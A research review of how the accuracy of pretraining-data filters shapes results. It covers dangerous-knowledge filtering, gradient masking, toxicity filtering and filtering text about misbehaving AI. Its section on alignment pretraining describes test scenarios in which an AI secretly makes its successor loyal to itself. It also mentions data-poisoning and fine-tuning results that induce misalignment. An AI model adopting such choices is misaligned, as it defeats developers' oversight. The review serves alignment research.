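| None | 0% | 39.7 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist, then lenient classifier | 2.0% | 33.7 | 55.8 |
| Blocklist, then strict classifier | 5.0% | 30.5 | 57.4 |
| Blocklist alone | 9.4% | 29.9 | 55.5 |

The lenient and strict filters use the same classifier with different cutoffs. The lenient one removes a document if any part of it scores above 0.5, and the strict one if any part scores above 0.0105. The lenient filter removed about 40% of the model's lead over chance and the strict one about 60%, and lowering the cutoff did not hurt general performance. This fits Rathi and Radford's advice to favor recall. Skipping the classifier removed nearly twice as many annealing documents but gained only another 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Most of the variation in the general scores comes from LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage.

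After 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, the filtered models still had less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered model. But they could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, and filtering the training data can't prevent that, however accurate the filter is.

### Limiting the harm from missed documents

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead train the model in a way that makes the documents a classifier misses less harmful. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Flagged documents change only the reserved part. For documents confidently classified as harmless, training switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. All other documents can change the whole network. After training,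 the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

Shilov and colleagues first tested the method on children's stories in English and Spanish, trying to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters. They knew the true language of every story, so they could choose exactly how much Spanish text to leave unflagged. When even a small share was unflagged, the model's Spanish improved quickly with ordinary filtering but much more slowly with masking.

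The difference can be measured as leakage, which is the amount of Spanish text that would teach an ordinary model as much Spanish as the tested model learned, divided by the amount the classifier missed. When the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, the model trained with masking learned only as much as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage for filtering is 100% by definition. Masking seems to leak less because, once flagged documents have taught the reserved part of the model some Spanish, unflagged Spanish text mostly changes that part too.

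Shilov and colleagues also varied recall and the false-alarm rate together. Masking removed Spanish better than filtering across most of the range, and its advantage was greatest when recall was between 40% and 80%. When recall was perfect, filtering did just as well. Masking usually left the model slightly worse at English.

The second test, on Wikipedia, involved a real classifier's mistakes. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's automatic topic labels to try to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model. They compared masking to two filters, a weak one that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to match each model's loss; a negative number means it would need more.

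| Method | Biology | Neighboring sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The strict filter removed slightly more of the model's biology knowledge than the weak one but did much more harm to its knowledge of neighboring sciences. Masking removed the most biology knowledge and did less harm to those sciences, although it slowed learning about everything else. The filtered models did better on general knowledge because they trained on more general text in place of the removed articles.

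*Suppression*, another addition to filtering, trains the model to be worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. *DETER* (2026) combines suppression with filtering and points out that documents the classifier misses still teach the model the subject, while wrongly flagged ones may make it worse at something useful. The paper tests the method on medical knowledge but does not systematically vary the classifier's quality.

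### Whether larger models need better classifiers

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues are more pessimistic about larger models. They cite research on data poisoning, which found that attackers needed to plant roughly the same number of documents to change a model's behavior even as models and datasets grew.

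If dangerous knowledge works the same way, developers will need higher recall as they train on more data. Suppose 10,000 missed documents are enough to teach a model something dangerous. A filter with 99% recall would miss that many in a pool of a billion documents, a million of them dangerous. If the pool and the number of dangerous documents both grew tenfold, the filter would need 99.9% recall to still miss only 10,000.

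Planted text is designed to affect the model, though, so ordinary documents on a dangerous subject may teach it less efficiently. Rathi and Radford's trend is more directly relevant, but it covers only small models and a harmless subject. They acknowledge that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn from the few examples the filter misses.

### Random errors and real ones

Accuracy predicts results better for these filters than for quality filters, provided that the classifiers being compared learn the same labels and remove the same share of text. This is probably mainly because the labels are closer to the goal. A label such as "medical" names the subject on which the researcher then tests the trained model. In the selection formula, this means a high correlation between label and usefulness, where usefulness is how much a document teaches the unwanted subject. The match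 isn't perfect, because some text may improve an ability without containing the relevant knowledge, as Rathi and Radford note. For toxicity, the gap between the label and the behavior that developers want to prevent can be wider.

The link is strongest for random errors, as the label-flipping experiment shows. Real classifiers also make systematic errors, which overall recall can hide. A filter that catches 95% of dangerous documents might miss one in twenty on every topic, or miss every informal discussion of laboratory technique and nothing else. Which pattern is more dangerous depends on what an attacker needs to know.

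Systematic errors also make it risky to compare classifiers on test documents chosen because they are easy to get. A prompted model may excel on documents written by another language model but misjudge web pages, and a blocklist built from scientific papers may miss the same information in a forum post. It would be better to measure recall on real web documents, separately for each topic and format.

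Such a measurement takes a lot of work because missed documents are rare. The cautious scorer passes about 989 million of the billion documents in the pool, and 50,000 of those are dangerous. A developer who checked the passed documents at random would have to read about 20,000, on average, to find a dangerous one.

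## Filters for toxicity and for text about AI: when the label is not the cause

Developers also filter pretraining text to change how a model behaves, for example to stop it from insulting people or deceiving its users. The label is less closely related to the goal here than when developers filter out dangerous knowledge. A page full of insults may teach a model to insult people, to recognize insults, or both. If the labeled documents don't cause the bad behavior, even a scorer that finds all of them won't produce a better-behaved model.

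### What toxicity filters remove

For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on filtered versions of the web collection C4. They scored each document with Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments that people had marked as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive others out of a discussion. They had each model continue each prompt 25 times and counted how often at least one continuation scored above 0.5 on the same classifier.

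| Highest score allowed in training | Documents kept | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic on average, but among continuations scoring above 0.75, they judged far fewer to be toxic than the classifier's scores implied. This gap grew as the researchers applied stronger measures against toxicity. After the strongest measures, most of the outputs that the classifier labeled toxic were false positives. For the model with the strictest training filter, 30% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

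Some of this gap would arise even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same. Suppose it flags 80% of toxic outputs and 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's outputs are toxic, 82% of the flagged outputs are toxic. If filtering reduces the toxic share to 1%, the proportion of flagged outputs that are toxic falls to 29%.

The classifier's systematic errors also affected what the models learned. It flagged tweets in African-American English more often than tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering increased the models' loss more on the African-American English tweets. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on text about women. An automatic test can't detect this damage if it uses the same classifier as the filter, because a model gets a better score by avoiding harmless words that the classifier flags.

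A more accurate classifier would make fewer of these mistakes, but it might not remove the trade-off between avoiding toxic text and recognizing it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on text filtered for toxicity or for quality, then fine-tuned them on various tasks. Toxicity filters made the models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognizing it. The models that recognized it best came from an inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents. So a developer building a content moderator may want the pages that a chatbot developer discards. For the moderator, the correlation between label and usefulness in the selection formula has the opposite sign, so a more accurate toxicity filter would produce a worse moderator.

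Filtering out the most toxic 39% of C4 also lowered the average score on question-answering tasks by 2.7%. Having less text probably isn't the whole reason, because a quality filter that removed 54% raised the average by 0.7%. However, quality filters made the models produce more toxic text. Longpre and colleagues found that books score high on both quality and toxicity, so a filter that favors good writing may let in more profanity. But removing the highest-quality pages also increased toxic output, which this overlap doesn't explain.

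### When toxic training text led to a less toxic model

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether seeing toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to correct in post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They trained billion-parameter models on mixtures of C4 and posts from the forum 4chan. The amount of C4 was fixed at about 20 billion tokens, and 4chan's share of the data ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture.

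Their hypothesis concerns how a network stores concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1, they define

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

A concept's entanglement is 0 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. Suppressing a highly entangled concept also disturbs the concepts whose directions overlap with its own. In tiny networks with four dimensions and twelve artificial concepts, rare concepts were more entangled than common ones, and they became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them.

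Li and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the billion-parameter models by training simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a small component of the network. The classifiers' average accuracy was about one percentage point higher for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the one trained on C4 alone. The model trained with 4chan text also had more heads whose activity allowed especially accurate detection, and this difference matters more than the average for correcting the model.

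The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. Steering shifts the activity of the 30 most informative heads away from toxicity as the model generates text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favor the better of two answers. The table gives the models' loss on ordinary web text and Perspective API scores, from 0 to 100, for their continuations of prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of text about demographic groups.

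| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

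The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model before treatment and less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering exaggerates this advantage because it also damaged the 4chan model's general ability more. In a fairer comparison, the 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the C4 model with medium steering (16.3 against 28.3) and had a lower loss (2.65 against 2.72). The benefit of 4chan text was small with supervised fine-tuning and large with DPO. With steering or DPO, the benefit shrank when 4chan text made up 20% of the data.

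Attacks designed to elicit harmful answers also succeeded less often against strongly steered models that had seen 4chan text (38.5%) than against those that had not (46%). With 200 attack prompts, this difference is only about 1.5 standard errors.

These results suggest that perfect accuracy might not be desirable. Suppose a fifth of a pool is text like 4chan's. A perfect scorer would remove all of it. A scorer that missed 44% of it at random, and made no other mistakes, would leave it as 10% of the training data. By the figures above, the less accurate scorer's model would be more toxic than the perfect scorer's straight after pretraining, but less toxic after DPO.

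The experiment didn't use a scorer to select documents, though. The researchers varied toxicity by choosing the source, so the toxic documents were also short, informal posts from one forum. A real filter would miss different documents, perhaps mostly politely worded hostility. The models were also small. Perspective API measures offensive language, so the study doesn't show whether text about fraud or deception would have a similar effect. A developer who releases a model's weights also can't rely on users to keep the steering on.

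### Text about misbehaving AI

Some researchers suspect that a model learns how an AI is supposed to behave from stories and articles about AI, including ones where the AI deceives or kills people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens.

The researchers used a list of keywords to find documents about AI. Some terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" and "RLHF" (a training method), were enough on their own for a document to be removed. Others led to removal only in combination, such as "robot" with "kills". The researchers removed 9.3% of the main pretraining documents this way and replaced them with random documents from the rest.

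The list of filter terms was developed using 529 labeled documents, 230 of which portrayed AI or other intelligent beings in conflict with humans. It was designed to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. Because these documents were used to write the list, recall on them can't be used to estimate its miss rate on other documents. Perfect recall on 230 new documents would suggest, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below about 1.3%. Precision was a lower priority, and "machine learning" and "transformers" were among the most common triggers, so the experiment tests the removal of most text about AI, including neutral text.

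To measure misalignment, Tice and colleagues gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers also generated documents in which AIs chose the good or bad action in such scenarios, and added them to some models' training data. When they added the documents throughout training, these made up about 1% of tokens. The table shows how often the models, when told they were an AI, chose the misaligned action in the scenarios that these documents were based on.

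| Change to pretraining data | Before post-training (%) | After post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 41.0 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 30.9 | 31.4 |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Misaligned examples added only at the end | 73.5 | 47.5 |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| Text about AI filtered out, aligned examples added | 4.2 | 10.6 |

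Filtering reduced misaligned choices by 14 percentage points before post-training and by 10 after it. When the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the reduction after post-training was only 6 points. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, and once they were present, filtering made little difference. On a separate set of scenarios, for which the researchers had generated no documents, good examples still reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% before post-training.

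The results for bad examples are harder to explain. A model trained on them throughout pretraining was *less* misaligned after post-training than one that never saw them, but a model trained on them only at the end was more misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier for post-training to target, much as Li and colleagues found for toxicity. If so, whether a document is harmful or useful can depend on when it appears in training, which a score based on the document alone can't capture.

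The scenarios are simple multiple-choice questions, and the researchers trained only one model for each version of the data. The models' preferences persisted after further training on programming and multiple-choice questions. But after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four main models, including the one trained on good examples, gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

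*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) also compared filtering with adding text. It used a classifier from *Safety Pretraining* (2025) that rates documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). One 3-billion-parameter model was not trained on documents rated 3 or higher. Another was trained on them, but with short comments added to them and to an equal amount of harmless text. In these comments, an AI assessed the content against a set of written principles. After identical post-training, the model trained with these comments throughout pretraining chose the risky action in moral dilemmas 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model. Filtering gave no such improvement.

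The classifier's errors may partly explain the filter's poor result. In an audit of 975 documents it had rated severely harmful, only 2.7% were severely harmful and 61% were benign. The audit did not measure how many harmful documents the classifier missed. Without testing a second filter based on a better classifier, we can't tell whether filtering failed because of these errors or because harmful documents did not cause the risky choices.

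### Harmless-looking text with harmful effects

Experiments on fine-tuning, which uses far less data than pretraining, show that text can cause bad behavior without looking harmful. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning models on false facts. One dataset contained instructions to assert the false fact, and the other described a world in which it was true. The instructions caused more misaligned answers for 11 of 12 facts, although the researchers saw no difference in harmful content between the datasets. Content filters that flagged 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice did not identify the more damaging dataset.

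Correct labels can also be uninformative. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the safety classifier WildGuard correctly labeled every example in a fine-tuning set of bad career advice as harmful. Identical labels can't show which examples contribute most to misalignment, so the researchers estimated each example's influence on the model's behavior and used the estimates to choose which examples to remove.

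No published study appears to have filtered pretraining text with several scorers of known accuracy and then tested how the resulting language models behaved. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) comes closest, but it studied fine-tuning. It used a language model to filter training examples, and giving this filter forecasts of how the data would affect behavior made it more accurate on a labeled set. On a real dataset of conversations, the filter with forecasts led to less misalignment than the ordinary one in three of four models and tied in the fourth. However, the paper measured accuracy and behavior on different data, and the forecasts may have changed what the filter looked for as well as how accurately it found it.

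Papers on scorers for harmful text usually report an accuracy figure but no such behavioral test. The classifier in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), for instance, has an F1 of 85% on its own test set.

### Whether missed documents matter more for behavior

Accuracy could matter more for behavior than for general quality, because a small amount of text may be enough to teach a model to misbehave. The documents planted by attackers, discussed under dangerous knowledge, are one example. In the study by Tice and colleagues, the misaligned examples added at the end made up less than 0.1% of the total (500 million tokens) but raised misaligned choices from 45% to 74% before post-training. If ordinary web text can have similar effects, a filter needs very high recall. Rathi and Radford found that flipping even a few labels weakened a medical filter. They expect their results to extend to filtering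 for alignment but did not test this.

But 500 million tokens is about 700,000 of these documents, and the model was trained on them in a concentrated period just before the test, whereas the documents a filter missed would be scattered throughout training.

An experiment with image generators suggests that the effect of scattered misses depends on their share of the data rather than their number. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 8 million images, of which 96,000 were unsafe, and another on 1 million images, including the same 96,000. Unsafe images made up 20.6% of the first model's output and 26.2% of the second's, mostly in response to prompts designed to elicit them. When the unsafe share was the same, models trained on 1 million and 8 million images produced similar amounts of unsafe images. If this holds for language models, a filter with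 fixed recall would lose little effectiveness as the pool grows.

In the same study, a stricter filter helped a little, but most of the unsafe output remained. Friedrich and colleagues trained one model without any image that a single classifier flagged, and 16.6% of its outputs were still unsafe. Removing every image flagged by any of four classifiers lowered the share to 13.6%. When they compared the two filters on sets of 769,000 images each, the shares were 15.3% and 13.8%, a gap of more than twice its standard error. The researchers suspect that the model combines harmless elements into unsafe pictures, which no filter for unsafe images could prevent. Fine-tuning on entirely safe images then raised the first model's unsafe share from 16.6% to 25.3%.

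Later training could also make a filter's accuracy irrelevant, but the evidence is mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews experiments that added documents about good behavior near the end of pretraining. In one, the benefits persisted through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. In another, they tended to disappear when the researchers trained the model to reason.

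The current evidence favors choosing the right attribute before improving a scorer's accuracy. In the experiments on toxic text and text about AI, changing the kind of text, or when it appeared in training, could reverse the effect on the finished model. Accuracy could still matter a great deal once a developer has found an attribute that causes bad behavior, especially if later training doesn't undo the effect.

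### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could label a large random sample of web documents for one attribute, such as portraying an AI that deceives people, and train several scorers on those labels. They could vary accuracy by using fewer training labels or flipping some at random, then measure recall on new documents. Each scorer would remove the same share of the pool. If 2% of documents have the attribute and every scorer removes 5%, the selections would differ as follows:

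| Scorer | Recall | Precision | Share with the attribute after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 5% | 2% | 2.0% |
| Weak | 50% | 20% | 1.1% |
| Strong | 90% | 36% | 0.2% |
| Perfect | 100% | 40% | 0% |

The researchers would train otherwise identical models on each selection and on the unfiltered pool, then repeat the experiment with a different attribute, such as toxicity. They would test the models' behavior after pretraining, after ordinary post-training, and after further training to reason. The tests should include longer tasks in which a model can deceive someone, and people should judge some of the results.

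If behavior improved steadily with recall at every stage, accuracy would matter. If no scorer for one attribute beat random removal but the scorers for another did, the choice of attribute would matter more than accuracy. If the models trained on different scorers' selections differed only before post-training, later training would have the most influence. Training on the perfect scorer's selection would also test whether removing every example is worse than leaving some in, as the 4chan experiment suggests.

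Such an experiment would need many runs. Filtering text about AI reduced misaligned choices by about 6 points after post-training with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt. If the benefit were proportional to recall, the strong and weak scorers would differ by only 2.3 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points between training runs, detecting that difference at twice its standard error would take about six runs per scorer. Tice and colleagues report 20,000 H100 hours per run, so comparing just these two scorers would take 240,000 hours.

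Smaller models would reduce the cost but might not show the effect. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, adding comments throughout pretraining reduced risky choices by about 2 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, compared with 18 points in the larger model, which was trained on five times as much text.
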